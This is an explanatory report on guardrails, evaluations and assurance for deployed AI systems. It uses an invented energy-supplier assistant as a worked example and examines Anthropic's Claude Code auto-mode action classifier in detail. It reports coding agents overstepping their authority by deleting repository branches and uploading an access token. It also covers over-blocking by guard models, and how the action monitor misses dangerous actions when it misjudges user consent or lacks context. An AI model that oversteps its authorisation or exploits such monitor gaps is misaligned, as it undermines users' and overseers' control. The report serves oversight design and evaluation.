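# Guardrails and evaluations in assurance frameworks for production AI systems

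## What it means to guard, evaluate and assure an AI system in use

A production AI system is an AI model together with the instructions, data, tools, checks and staff around it, serving real users. Examples include a bank's chatbot and the software that sorts a hospital's referral letters. The organisation that puts such a system into use is its deployer, whether or not it also built the model. Deployers try to keep these systems within bounds with guardrails, a loose term for measures ranging from word filters to a manager's approval. They use evaluations to measure how good the outputs are. They need assurance when a regulator, a board or a customer asks why they should believe the results. Accountants used the term "assurance" long before it was applied to AI.

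### The model and the system around it

Many production AI systems contain a large language model, a program trained on a large amount of text to answer or continue the text it receives. Sun, Parker and colleagues (2026), in *Defining AI Models and AI Systems*, reviewed the academic literature and more than 80 regulatory, standards and policy documents, and found the boundary between "model" and "system" unclear. Most official definitions derive from a few texts by the OECD, an intergovernmental economic body, whose own usage shifted between 2019 and 2024. They propose narrow definitions that are fairly easy to apply. A model is the trained parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) plus the architecture that specifies how to compute with them. A system is one or more models, an interface that receives inputs and delivers outputs, and the configuration that connects these with any other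 components.

By this test, much of what a customer would take for the AI's behaviour comes from outside the model. The system prompt, the standing instructions a deployer writes for the model, has no trained parameters, so it is part of the system. So is a store of documents that the software searches before the model answers. The Digital Transformation Agency's *Australian Government AI technical standard* calls connecting a model to trusted data in this way "grounding", which leaves the model unchanged. Filters on inputs and outputs are also part of the system, though a trained filter has parameters of its own and may count as a model. Fine-tuning, which is further training on a smaller set of examples, does change the model.

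It is harder to decide whether staff count as part of an AI system. The OECD's 2019 scheme allowed for human "sensors" and "actuators", so a credit-scoring program and the bank employees who act on its scores could together form one AI system. Sun and colleagues treat this as an ambiguity, and it probably is one for a lawyer allocating duties. It makes sense to include the staff when asking what reaches the customer, because a clerk who can reject the model's output affects the result.

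Document titles do not reliably show whether a developer is describing a model or a system. OpenAI published a "model card" for GPT-3 and switched to "system cards" from GPT-4 onward, while Google DeepMind's model card for Gemini 3 Pro describes product-level safety filtering. A deployer therefore has to check whether a published score applies to the model alone or to the model combined with other components. AI agents, which take actions as well as producing text, do not need a third category. The European Commission reasons that an agent will typically contain a model and count as a system, since it will usually have some form of interface.

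AlienChat was a subscription chatbot app that ran on another company's language model. Its two developers were found guilty by a Shanghai district court in September 2025 of producing obscene materials for profit. The developers had argued that the ability to write sexual text was inherent in the model and that their app merely exposed it. The court looked at what they had added: modified system prompts, safety constraint settings and the design of the interaction. On Sun and colleagues' reading, the main issue was why the app routinely produced such text, rather than whether the model could, and the court attributed this to how the developers had deployed the model.

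A US lawsuit settlement restricted the database of Clearview AI, a facial recognition company, but left its algorithm unchanged. The company could still sell the algorithm, without the faceprints, to customers in most of the country. Regulators across Europe objected to the whole process, from the mass collection of photographs to their conversion into biometric identifiers.

Singapore's AI Verify Foundation, a non-profit that belongs to the country's infocomm regulator, launched a pilot in February 2025 that paired organisations running generative AI applications with outside testing firms. The rules required the firms to test the application, not just the underlying model. The foundation's *Testing Real World GenAI Systems* gives two reasons. The first is context, since invented facts may be much less acceptable in a healthcare application than in an internal staff helpdesk. The second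 is complexity, since each data source or business process that a deployer connects to the model adds a place where something can fail, even when the model works correctly. Engineers distinguish verification, which confirms that a product meets its specified requirements, from validation, which confirms that it meets the requirements of a particular intended use. Even after a supplier has verified a model, each deployer still needs to validate its own use of it.

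The model itself can still be at fault. In 2023 Italy's data protection authority temporarily restricted ChatGPT, partly over the personal data OpenAI had used in training. The service resumed after OpenAI added transparency and user-rights mechanisms to the system. But a disclosure notice does not remove anything from a model's parameters, and OpenAI did not publicly clarify whether it had removed or isolated the personal data it had already trained on.

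### An invented example: the energy supplier's assistant

Suppose an energy supplier runs an assistant that handles 200,000 customer conversations a month. It answers billing questions from company documents and can grant credits of up to £50. The supplier, the assistant and every figure about them are invented. The supplier has written down four stated goals, a stated goal being a written statement of what the system should do or must not do, against which someone can judge its outputs:

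1. Answers match the tariff documents.
2. Credits follow the written rule.
3. No customer's data reaches another customer.
4. Anyone who says they cannot pay goes through to a person.

An output that breaks any of these is unacceptable. Suppose that, without checks, 1% of conversations, or 2,000 a month, would contain an unacceptable output. The 1% is illustrative, not an estimate for real assistants. It also combines faults of very different severity. A credit granted against the rule costs the supplier £50 at most. The supplier cannot undo the disclosure of one customer's address and payment history to another, and a standard payment reminder may cause real harm to a customer who cannot afford heating.

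The goals also differ in how easy they are to check. Tariff answers and credits can be compared against a document. Wrongly refusing a credit breaks the rule as much as wrongly granting one, but is easier to miss because no money moves. Spotting a customer who cannot pay requires interpreting what they type. For example, "I'll have to leave this one till next month" might mean that the customer is in hardship or that they are waiting for payday.

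The same model could instead draft answers for the supplier's call-centre staff, with no access to accounts and no power to grant credits. A trained employee would read each draft before speaking and may well catch a wrong sentence about a tariff, and the model could not grant a wrongful credit. The supplier could reasonably accept the model for this use and reject it, as it stands, for the customer assistant.

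### Three working definitions

*Guardrail.* A guardrail is a measure meant to stop a system in use from producing or acting on an unacceptable output, or to limit the harm. The question it addresses is what stops a bad output. The word comes from the road: Krantz and Jonker (2025), in *What are AI guardrails?*, an explainer for IBM, compare AI guardrails to highway barriers, which keep a car on course without slowing it down. (The comparison is a little kind to the software. The same two authors list delay from real-time filtering among the difficulties.)

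The meaning of "guardrail" varies a lot. Krantz and Jonker include policies, technical controls, monitoring and even the cleaning of training data. The first item in the Australian Government's *The 10 guardrails* calls for an overall owner for AI use, an AI strategy and any training the organisation needs, none of which an engineer would probably call a guardrail. The working definition leaves out data cleaning, which happens before a system is in use, and treats monitoring, which measures a system already in use, as a separate activity. It covers both technical guardrails, such as a program that rejects any credit above £50, and non-technical ones, which work only when people act on them, such as a policy that a supervisor must approve repeat credits.

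An *evaluation* is a planned measurement of a system's outputs against a stated criterion, used to find out how often bad outputs occur. In AI, the word has come to mean testing, often against a fixed set of questions.

The planning matters because almost any result can pass for success when the target is vague. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), guidance from a group of nine countries and the EU, asks evaluators to decide why they are measuring, exactly what they are measuring and what they are leaving out before they run any tests. For the energy supplier, "answer quality" would be too vague. The supplier could instead measure the share of billing answers in which every price and date agrees with the tariff document in force that day, as long as it acknowledges that this measure ignores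 tone and completeness. The guidance is mainly about testing models, but its advice on realism also suits whole systems. For a customer-facing application, the prompts, interaction style and task difficulty should resemble real usage. Five hundred tidy questions from the supplier's own billing team would not test how the system responds to a customer who pastes in half a bill and asks two things at once.

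There are still few agreed methods for evaluating AI systems. *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, which introduces a draft on benchmark testing from the US standards agency NIST, describes consistent evaluation practices as "only beginning to emerge". In August 2026 NIST was seeking feedback on another draft. UMBC (2026), a university in Maryland, summarised it as a four-stage method for designing tests around the risks and objectives of an organisation's own system.

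Assurance means giving others justified confidence in a specific claim about a system. The UK government's *Introduction to AI assurance* (2024) traces the term to accountancy, from which it spread to fields such as cyber security and quality management. Security specialists gave it a narrow sense, and one of the definitions still listed in NIST's glossary is grounds for confidence that the security controls in an information system are effective. The standards bodies ISO, IEC and IEEE now define it more broadly in *Systems and software engineering* (2025), as "grounds for justified confidence that a claim has been or will be achieved".

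That standard strictly defines a "claim" as a true-or-false statement that a clearly defined property stays within limits, for a given period and under stated conditions, with a limit on the uncertainty. "From January to June, in English-language chats, at most one credit in 200 breaks the written rule, and we are 95% confident of that" qualifies, because evidence could show it to be false. "Our assistant is safe" does not, because it specifies no clearly defined property, limits, period, conditions or uncertainty. Specialists often set out the reasoning from evidence to claim in a written argument called an assurance case.

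ISO/IEC/IEEE defines assurance as the grounds for confidence, whereas the UK government describes it as a process of measuring, evaluating and communicating, which makes evaluation part of assurance. Keeping the two terms separate is more useful, because a deployer can measure something carefully and never show anyone outside the team why the result deserves trust. The ISO/IEC/IEEE standard also excludes the assurance of services that someone operates and manages on an ongoing basis, such as the energy supplier's assistant, so applying its vocabulary to AI systems in use stretches it beyond its intended scope.

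Deployers can easily answer one of the three questions and assume they have answered the others. *AI guardrails are not enough and governance teams should understand why*, from the IAPP, a professional association for privacy specialists, advises governance teams to ask not just whether guardrails exist but which risks they miss, how consistent they are, and what evidence there is that they work reliably.

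### False negatives and false positives

A check that sorts outputs into acceptable and unacceptable can make two kinds of error. Its false negative rate is the share of unacceptable outputs that it lets through, and its false positive rate is the share of acceptable outputs that it blocks or flags. As with a medical test, "positive" means that the check reported a problem. Both rates also apply to human reviewers. For example, a supervisor who reviews credits will approve some bad ones and hold up some good ones.

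Suppose the energy supplier adds a filter that blocks suspicious answers, and someone knows the truth about all 200,000 conversations in a month. The filter's results, like the supplier, are invented.

| Conversations | Filter blocks | Filter lets through | Total | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| With an unacceptable output | 1,800 | 200 | 2,000 | False negative rate: 200 ÷ 2,000 = 10% |
| With only acceptable outputs | 3,960 | 194,040 | 198,000 | False positive rate: 3,960 ÷ 198,000 = 2% |

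The two percentages are easy to misread because they have different denominators. The two per cent error rate produces almost twenty times as many mistakes as the ten per cent rate, because acceptable conversations are so much more common than bad ones. The supplier could also correctly describe the 200 misses as one in ten of the bad conversations or as one in a thousand of all conversations, and would presumably use the second figure in its advertising.

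Evaluators often report recall and precision instead. Recall is the share of unacceptable cases that the filter catches, here 90%, which is 100% minus the false negative rate. Precision is the share of blocked conversations that should have been blocked, here 1,800 out of 5,760, or about 31%. Unlike the two error rates, precision depends on how common bad outputs are. If a better model cut them from 2,000 a month to 200, the same filter with the same error rates would catch 180 and wrongly block 3,996, and its precision would drop to about 4%.

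A deployer can usually trade one kind of error for the other. Many filters give each output a score and block it above some threshold. Krantz and Jonker explain that a lower threshold catches more problems but also flags more safe content. If the supplier lowers its threshold so that the false negative rate falls from 10% to 5% and the false positive rate rises from 2% to 6%, 100 fewer bad conversations get through each month, but the filter blocks 7,920 more good ones. That might be acceptable for preventing leaks of customer data, but it seems hard to justify for small errors about tariffs, particularly if each blocked customer then rings the call centre. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science gives the similar example of a hiring tool, where the business can choose to favour recall to avoid missing strong candidates, or precision to keep out underqualified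 ones.

In practice, the supplier would not have this table, because its logs would record which conversations the filter blocked but not which were unacceptable. To find out, someone has to check a sample of conversations against the tariff documents and the credit rule, and they will also accept some unacceptable conversations and reject some acceptable ones.

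## Technical guardrails and how they work

A technical guardrail is one that software applies automatically to each case. Production systems usually have several, at different points between a user's message and the system's response. Some check a number against a limit, while others estimate whether text is acceptable. Deployers can rely on these two kinds to very different degrees.

### The path of one request

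Suppose a customer of the energy supplier logs in and types, "You charged me twice in March. Can I have £30 back?" The request passes through seven steps, which, like the supplier, are invented.

The software first sets access permissions, before the model runs, using the customer's login and ignoring the text of their message. It gives the assistant a temporary credential that opens only that customer's account, and a credit tool that accepts amounts up to £50. If the login service is down, the assistant gets no credential and can answer only general questions about tariffs. It is worse if an engineer sets the permissions too broadly, because nothing looks wrong until one customer's data appears in another's chat.

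The system then checks the message. SE-ML's *Apply Layered Guardrails to ML System Behaviour*, an entry in a catalogue of engineering practices, recommends enforcing the expected format and range and rejecting or flagging malformed input. *Persona Guardrail* (2026) reports that most prompts to Uber's production guardrail are under 1,000 tokens (a token is a word or part of one), and that the system rejects the few that exceed its limit before running the model, to protect response times. If the energy supplier set such a limit too low, it would reject messages from customers who paste in a whole bill. The supplier's input check also includes a classifier that looks for signs that a customer cannot pay and passes those conversations to a person. When the classifier misses one, the conversation continues as an ordinary billing query and nobody notices.

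Next the software fetches documents for the model to draw on. It can restrict the search to this customer's own bills and the current tariff documents, so that the model never receives last year's prices or a neighbour's statement. If the search finds nothing, the software should hand the conversation over, because otherwise the model may answer from what it learned in training. The restriction depends on correct labels. If someone has labelled an old tariff as current, the model will quote the wrong price, and a later check against the same file will not catch the error.

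The model also receives standing instructions, such as "quote prices only from the documents supplied". These make the wanted answer more likely but do not block other answers by themselves, and the software raises no error when the model does not follow them.

The output check runs on the draft answer before the customer sees it. A program can check each price and date against the tariff document, and a classifier can look for another customer's details. If the draft fails, the supplier can have the model try again, send a fixed apology or pass the conversation to staff. SE-ML advises sending low-confidence outputs to a fallback or a human reviewer.

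The model cannot issue the £30 refund directly. It has to produce a structured request containing an account number, an amount and a reason. A program then checks that the account matches the login, that the amount is within the £50 limit and that the billing records show the claimed double charge. If the billing database does not respond, the program refuses the request and queues it for a clerk, and the customer waits a day.

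Finally, the software logs every step and keeps running totals. The £50 limit caps a single credit, but if something went wrong in all 200,000 conversations, the supplier could lose £10 million in a month. The software therefore also needs an automatic cut-off, which engineers call a circuit breaker. For example, it could disable the credit tool once credits pass £2,000 in an hour. SE-ML describes a circuit breaker that stops calls to a model when its error rate passes a threshold, and also recommends time limits on every call and a cap on retries. A circuit breaker acts only after some harm has happened, and it stops working if the logging it relies on fails.

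### When a check cannot run

Any of these checks can crash or time out, so the supplier has to decide in advance whether conversations then stop (failing closed) or continue unchecked (failing open).

At 200,000 conversations a month, the assistant handles about 274 an hour, and on average fewer than three of those would contain an unacceptable output. If the output check is down for an hour, failing open exposes customers to those outputs, while failing closed turns away about 271 customers whose conversations would have been fine, many of whom will ring the call centre.

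Whether a check should fail closed (block requests when it breaks) or fail open (let them through) depends on what it protects. Checks on credits and account data should fail closed, since a delayed credit is a nuisance and the supplier cannot undo a disclosure. Checks on general questions about tariffs could probably fail open, with a link to the published prices. Neither option suits the check for customers who cannot pay. If it breaks, the safest course is to send every conversation about payment to a person, as long as there are enough people to take them.

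### Fixed rules, trained classifiers and judges

*SoK* (Wang, Ji et al., 2025) surveys guardrails against deliberate misuse of large language models (LLMs) and divides them by technique into rule-based, model-based and LLM-based. The energy supplier's checks can be divided the same way.

A fixed rule is a condition that a programmer has written down. The credit tool pays out only if the account belongs to the logged-in customer and the amount is at most £50. The tool doesn't use the conversation in this check, so if the model misread a bill and requested £5,000, the tool would reject the request however well the model justified it. A permission limit therefore holds whatever text the model produces, including text that nobody thought to test.

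That guarantee assumes that the code is correct and that there is no other route to the money. It also covers only the condition itself, so the £50 limit does not prevent a £30 credit to a customer whom the supplier never overcharged. Many rules that people care about cannot be expressed as permissions. *When "Do Not" Is Not Deny* (2026) examined the security rules that developers write in CLAUDE.md files, which are plain-language instructions for the coding agent Claude Code, and measured how many matched a permission control built into the product. An automated count put the share at 16.6%, but a sample labelled by people suggested that the true share was well below that. The rule "never commit secrets", for example, had no equivalent, because a permission rule can block a command or a file path but does not inspect what a file contains.

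A trained classifier learns from labelled examples to give each text a score, and the guardrail blocks any text that scores above a threshold. No programmer wrote the scoring rule, so nobody can verify it for every possible text. Evaluators can only measure its error rates on a sample, and those rates can change drastically on texts unlike the sample. For example, the guard model in *HiveTraceGuard-Pro* (2026) wrongly flagged 4.3% of harmless responses in one test set and 56.3% in another.

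Classifiers also differ in whether they more often block harmless queries or allow harmful ones. *When Medical Safety Alignment Fails* (2026) tested several on 1,100 high-risk medical queries and 1,000 harmless clinical questions. The smallest version of Llama Guard 3 blocked 98.6% of the high-risk queries and 7.4% of the harmless ones, while OpenAI's moderation model blocked 46.0% and 0.2%. A better classifier can reduce both errors. *Persona Guardrail* lists five sets of results, including one with 36 false blocks and 47 false approvals and another with 87 and 488.

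A deployer can instead give a second language model the written rule and the conversation, and ask it to judge whether the output complies. The supplier could then change the rule by editing a sentence, with no retraining. The judge can also use the rest of the conversation to work out whether "I'll have to leave this one till next month" means the customer is in financial hardship or is just waiting for payday. But it still makes some mistakes, usually costs more per verdict than a small classifier, and may share blind spots with the model it is checking.

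A language model acting as a judge can block a lot of harmless work. *Privacy-Preserving Topology-Guided Safety for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems via Federated Graph Learning* (2026) measured how often different guards did this on six standard benchmarks. The judge blocked between 17% and 54% of harmless work, and on a set of coding problems its false alarms lowered the system's accuracy by 24.4 percentage points. Qwen3Guard, a trained guard model, blocked no harmless work, but this alone is not a reason to recommend it, because a guard that never raises false alarms may also catch very little.

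### The action classifier in Claude Code

Claude Code, an Anthropic product, edits files, runs commands and fetches web pages on a developer's own machine. It used to ask for the developer's approval before most of these actions. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (March 2026) describes a mode in which a second model reviews the actions instead. By December, auto mode was the built-in default for interactive sessions in the terminal and the VS Code editor, according to Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode*.

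The main target was what Anthropic calls overeager behaviour, where an agent pursues the user's goal in ways the user never authorised. In two incidents the company logged, one agent deleted remote branches of a code repository after misinterpreting an instruction, and another uploaded an engineer's access token to an internal computing cluster.

Auto mode sorts proposed actions into three tiers:

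1. Tools that cannot change anything, such as file reads and text search, run at once. So do actions that the user's own rules allow, although auto mode suspends any rule broad enough to permit arbitrary code. Otherwise the most dangerous commands would skip review.
2. Edits to files inside the project folder also run at once, because the developer can review them later through version control.
3. Everything else goes to the classifier, including shell commands, web requests and changes outside the project.

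The classifier has two stages. The first is a fast filter that outputs yes or no and is instructed to err towards blocking. If it flags an action, a slower stage takes the same input, reasons through it step by step and gives the final verdict. Both stages use a general language model working from a written prompt, so the classifier is a judge in the sense used above. The model was Claude Sonnet 4.6 in March and Sonnet 5 by September.

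In the March design, the classifier received only the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, meaning the commands it proposed to run. The software removed the agent's own prose so that a persuasive rationalisation could not influence the verdict. It also removed the contents of files and web pages, where an outsider might have planted instructions. (A separate check scans that material and adds a warning for the agent if it looks suspicious.) These removals leave the classifier with less context. If the agent proposes to cancel job "abc123" and the user never mentioned that ID, the classifier cannot tell whether the agent looked it up or made it up.

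Anthropic tested the classifier with other inputs. It did worse on overeager actions when it also received the agent's messages and the tool results. It missed the fewest overeager actions when it received only the tool calls, but it blocked actions that users had clearly requested. According to Anthropic, by September the classifier also received the project's CLAUDE.md file and no longer received tool calls for simple lookups.

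When an action is blocked, the agent receives the refusal and looks for a safer way to do the task. After 3 consecutive blocks or 20 in total, auto mode pauses and the developer goes back to approving actions by hand. An allowed action resets the count of consecutive blocks but not the total. In March, the software ended unattended sessions at either limit. By September, it left the blocked action undone and let the agent continue, which seems a weaker protection against an agent that keeps trying.

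Auto mode's main check fails closed, so an action does not run if the classifier returns no usable verdict. One of the error messages that Anthropic lists includes the words "is blocking it for safety". The review of a subagent's finished work is more lenient (a subagent is a helper that the main agent starts). If a separate safety system refuses the review request, the software still passes on the subagent's results, with a warning to treat them as untrusted.

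The documentation also distinguishes rules from classifiers. If a user types "don't push" into the chat, the classifier will treat this as a reason to block pushes. But it finds the instruction by rereading the conversation each time, and the instruction can disappear when the software condenses a long session. Anthropic tells users who want "a hard guarantee" to add a deny rule, which applies in every mode, including the one that skips permission prompts.

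### Test results

Anthropic's March tests used 10,000 real actions from its employees' sessions, 52 real overeager actions that an employee had refused or someone had flagged afterwards, and 1,000 synthetic attempts to send data out.

| | False positive rate, 10,000 real actions | False negative rate, 52 real overeager actions | False negative rate, 1,000 synthetic data leaks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast filter alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
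| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

The reasoning stage receives only the actions the fast filter has flagged, so it can release actions but cannot catch any the filter missed. Based on the table, it released about 95% of the filter's false alarms and about 11% of the overeager actions the filter had caught. Anthropic accepted more misses in return for far fewer interruptions.

In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had correctly identified the danger but misjudged whether the user had consented to the action. For example, one user had said "clean up the PR" (a pull request, or proposed code change) without mentioning force-pushing, which overwrites a branch's history. Anthropic tried rewording the classifier's prompt but found no change whose benefits outweighed its drawbacks.

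Anthropic tested its own product on its own staff's work, and 52 cases are too few to make the 17% figure precise. It calls auto mode a substantial improvement for people who had been skipping permission checks altogether, but "arguably a regression" for anyone who carefully reviews every action.

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026) gives newer figures. The classifier blocked 937 of 1,053 planted dangerous commands, or 89%, far more than human testers caught when shown the same commands. These commands were "clearly dangerous", so the 11% miss rate does not show that the 17% miss rate for ambiguous cases has improved. Apollo Research, a UK safety company working with Anthropic, also ran synthetic attacks, and the miss rate fell from 12% to 7% after Anthropic gave the classifier more information about the environment it protects. Some of those attacks came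 from a set that Anthropic never had access to, which makes the improvement more convincing. The article gives no new false positive rate, so nobody outside the company can tell how many more harmless actions the stricter classifier blocks.

Of the August results, the least informative about the classifier comes from an evaluation that Anthropic commissioned from Trajectory Labs. None of 720 attempts to hijack the agent through outside content succeeded against the three Claude models running in auto mode. But the average success rate against Anthropic's latest models was only 0.09% even with the safeguards off, so there was almost nothing for the classifier to stop.

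### Why most blocks can be wrong

With a false negative rate of 10% and a false positive rate of 2%, only about 31% of the energy supplier's blocks are right. The general formula, with *p* for the share of conversations that are bad, *m* for the false negative rate and *f* for the false positive rate, is:

share of blocks that are right = *p*(1 − *m*) ÷ [*p*(1 − *m*) + (1 − *p*)*f*]

With *p* at 1%, the share of blocks that are correct is 0.009 ÷ (0.009 + 0.0198), or 31%. Making the filter more sensitive hardly helps, because even if it caught every bad conversation at the same false positive rate, only 34% of its blocks would be correct. The false positive rate would have to fall from 2% to about 0.9% for half of the blocks to be correct, and to about 0.1% for nine in ten.

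The two medical classifiers show how much this matters. Their error rates would not carry over to questions about electricity bills, but if they did, neither classifier would be obviously better. Llama Guard would catch 1,972 of the 2,000 bad conversations but wrongly block 14,652 others, so 12% of its blocks would be right. OpenAI's model would catch only 920 and wrongly block 396, so 70% of its blocks would be right.

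The supplier could reduce wrong blocks by adding a reasoning stage that reviews flagged conversations. If this stage released false and true alarms at the same rates as Anthropic's, wrong blocks would fall from 3,960 to about 186, and about 90% of the remaining blocks would be right. However, the number of bad conversations getting through would double, from 200 to 400.

A count of blocks is weak evidence that a guardrail is working. Anthropic reports that about 10% of Claude Code sessions at the payroll company Gusto included a block, and calls this evidence that the classifier is "doing real work without slowing legitimate tasks". The figure would be the same if most of those blocks were mistakes.

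### Delay and over-blocking

Wang and colleagues define a guardrail's extra delay as the average response time with the guardrail minus the average without it. NVIDIA's *Measuring the Effectiveness and Performance of AI Guardrails in Generative AI Applications* measured this for a simple chatbot that answers from company documents, on 215 test interactions:

| Checks in place | Average response time | Policy violations detected |
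|---|---|---|
| Instructions and documents only | 0.91 s | 75% |
| Content check on input and output | 1.29 s | 83% |
| Plus a check for attempts to defeat the safeguards | 1.36 s | 89% |
| Plus a check that the conversation stays on topic | 1.44 s | 99% |

The three additions take about half a second, most of it for the content check. NVIDIA, which sells these checks, ran the test on an older model, Llama 3.1, so the absolute times are dated. The published results also omit the false positive rate. Without it, the last column is hard to interpret, because a chatbot that refused every request would score 100%.

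Delay varies far more across designs. *Benchmarking Jailbreak Guardrails for Embodied Agents* (2026) timed guardrails on harmless tasks given to AI agents that plan a robot's actions. With the slowest guardrail, the agent took 20.4 times as long as it did without one. With the fastest, it took 0.91 times as long, perhaps because a wrongly blocked task ends early. Claude Code limits the delay by letting file reads and most project edits skip the classifier, so the delay comes mainly from shell commands and network requests.

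The robot agents lost usefulness mainly because guardrails blocked harmless tasks. Without a guardrail, the agent completed 61.9% of the harmless tasks. When one guardrail checked the agent's plan, it raised false alarms on 26.8% of them, and completion dropped to 45.2%. Giving the same guardrail the agent's camera image too cut false alarms to 18.1% and raised completion to 50.7%, but it also weakened the guardrail's response to harmful instructions.

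The 2% false positive rate in the energy supplier's example is realistic, if slightly low. *PGuard* (2026) reports that its guard models blocked about 3.7% to 5.1% of harmless text queries from real traffic, and 2.3% to 2.8% of harmless responses. On benchmarks designed to measure over-refusal, the same family of models blocked more queries, averaging 6% to 15%. A supplier that tested only with awkward cases would overestimate the harm to ordinary customers, but without those cases it could overlook a group of customers whose phrasing keeps setting off the filter.

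Even a low rate of wrong blocks adds up over a long task. If a Claude Code session sends 200 harmless actions to the classifier and each has a 0.4% chance of being wrongly blocked, independently of the others, there is a 55% chance of at least one wrong block. At the fast filter's 8.5% rate, the developer could expect 17. Anthropic makes wrong blocks tolerable by having the agent try another route, but a customer of the energy supplier whose conversation is stopped has to phone. If half of the 3,960 wrongly blocked customers did so and each call cost £4, the calls would cost about £7,900 a month, or £4.40 for each bad conversation the filter stopped. That is a low price for preventing a disclosure of personal data, but a high one for correcting a tariff error of a few pence.

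Each added check can block more good conversations by mistake. Five checks that each block 2% of good conversations would together block almost 10% if their errors were independent, or about 19,000 of the supplier's 198,000 good conversations a month. If all five blocked the same good conversations, the total would stay at 2%, but checks that overlap that much probably miss the same bad conversations too.

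*How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (2026) counts a false refusal whenever a harmless prompt gets no answer, whether a filter or the model was responsible, because the user cannot tell the difference. With no effective safeguard in place, the model refused 8% of 100 harmless prompts. The highest rate, 39%, occurred with a safeguard that only adds instructions priming the model to refuse and has no filter.

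## Non-technical guardrails and how they work

A non-technical guardrail works only when people act on it. The energy supplier's credit tool will refuse a £60 credit even when nobody is watching, but a policy that a supervisor must approve repeat credits does nothing until a supervisor reads the request. Organisations still need such policies because many rules are too vague to write as code and because somebody has to answer for the result.

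### The main kinds

The table shows how the energy supplier might use each kind. The details are invented.

| Guardrail | At the energy supplier | Who has to act |
|---|---|---|
| Rule on where the system may be used | The assistant handles billing but not disconnections | Managers planning new uses |
| Acceptable-use policy | Staff may not paste customer records into other AI tools | Every employee |
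| Human approval | A supervisor approves any second credit to the same customer | The supervisor |
| Staff training | Advisers learn how hardship sounds in a chat transcript | Trainers and advisers |
| Named owner | The head of customer service answers for the assistant and can switch it off | That one manager |
| Release decision | A new version goes live only after the owner signs | The owner |
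| Incident reporting | Staff report any disclosure of customer data the same day | Whoever notices it |
| Contract | The model's provider gives 30 days' notice of any change | The provider, and whoever reads the notice |
| Law | A regulator can fine the supplier for mistreating customers in hardship | The regulator, and managers who want to avoid the fine |

Human approval and release decisions both rely on a person's judgment, but at very different scales. A supervisor may spend ten seconds on a credit request. The owner can spend a week on a release, because that one decision covers 200,000 conversations a month. But a release decision cannot catch a fault that appears afterwards.

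CDDO's *Governing AI-Enabled Public Services at Scale* (2026), a reference model for the UK public sector, combines several of these guardrails. Each service gets a single accountable owner and one of four risk tiers. Services that affect vulnerable groups go into the top tier, and the energy supplier's hand-over of customers who cannot pay would probably belong there too. A service then moves through a pilot, two test phases and live operation, and at the end of each phase the people in charge can delay it or send it back for changes. They also set accuracy thresholds before launch, and a top-tier service that gets fewer than 95% of its test tasks right has to pause. Such a threshold is a non-technical guardrail if somebody has to read the result and stop the service.

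Naming an accountable owner is easier than settling who can refuse a launch. Australia's Department of Health and Aged Care names its Chief Digital Information Officer as the official accountable for AI and gives a contact for reporting AI incidents. CDDO also wants a named person to be able to pause, disable or roll back any AI component in use, but its model is unclear about who has the authority to refuse a launch. In one passage, a departmental assurance board approves the decision to go live, but in the table of responsibilities the accountable owner makes that decision and the board only advises. In practice, the board and the owner could each assume that the other would refuse.

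Contracts and laws act less directly on any single output. They change what people do beforehand or determine who pays afterwards. For example, under CDDO's model, if an outside provider changes the model behind a top-tier service, the service halts until staff retest it and the owner signs it off. A deployer can follow that rule only if it learns of the change, which usually requires a contract obliging the provider to give notice and an employee who reads the notice when it arrives.

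### The chain of human steps

All of these guardrails depend on a person knowing the rule, noticing that it applies to the case in front of them, having the time and authority to act, and then acting. If any of these is missing, the guardrail fails, usually without an error message.

The energy supplier's fourth stated goal is that anyone who says they cannot pay reaches a person. A classifier screens for these customers and transfers those it detects to an adviser, who should offer a payment plan. Suppose 1,000 customers a month say they cannot pay. The percentages below are invented, and each applies only to customers who passed the previous step.

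| Step | Share that succeeds | Customers remaining |
|---|---|---|
| The classifier spots the customer and transfers them | 90% | 900 |
| The adviser knows the hardship rule | 95% | 855 |
| The adviser notices that the rule applies | 90% | 770 |
| The adviser has the time and authority to offer a plan | 80% | 616 |
| The adviser offers the plan | 95% | 585 |

No step looks terrible, but more than 400 of the 1,000 customers get no payment plan. The supplier might not notice, because its goal is written in terms of transfers and it would record 900 successes.

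The table also suggests that money would be better spent on the time-and-authority step than on the classifier. A classifier that caught 95% of these customers would get a plan to about 32 more people a month, compared with about 110 more if the time-and-authority step rose from 80% to 95%. That rise might require hiring advisers, or only letting the existing ones agree a plan without asking a manager.

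False alarms use up the advisers' time. If the classifier also flags 2% of the other 199,000 conversations, it sends 3,980 extra customers to the same queue, and only 18% of that queue are unable to pay. At ten minutes per customer, the whole queue takes about 813 hours a month, which is more than five full-time jobs at 150 hours each. A supplier that had planned for only the 900 genuine cases would have hired one adviser. The overloaded advisers would also come to expect ordinary billing queries, making it harder to notice a customer who really has no money.

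### A test with 1,053 people

Human approval is the best-measured non-technical guardrail because coding agents request it so often. In August 2026, Anthropic published a comparison between people and the classifier that reviews actions in Claude Code's auto mode.

A research vendor hired 1,053 professional testers to work in an environment set up for a coding study. They knew it was a study and that someone was evaluating them, but not on what. Partway through each session, the software replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Nothing dangerous ran, even if the tester approved the command. The classifier judged the same commands.

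The testers stopped 143 of the commands, or 13.6%, and the classifier stopped 937, or 89%. Anthropic also reports how many commands only one of them stopped, and the rest of the table follows by subtraction:

| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester refused | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

With this many testers, chance could move the human figure by only about two percentage points either way, which is far too little to explain the gap. Adding a tester after the classifier would have stopped just six more commands.

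The testers had the authority to refuse, since it took one click. Many presumably knew that the command was dangerous, or would have known if asked, but most likely failed to notice it. Testers blocked about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the classifier's rate stayed flat. Habituation is the obvious explanation, but it may not be the only one, because Anthropic does not explain how the vendor chose when the dangerous prompt appeared. If it came late mainly for people who worked quickly, some of the drop reflects differences between the testers rather than the length of the session.

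The 13.6% probably does not apply to every human reviewer, because the testers were not working on their own projects and had nothing to lose if a command wiped the disk. A developer with two years of work in the folder would probably read more carefully, but I doubt this would close a 75-point gap.

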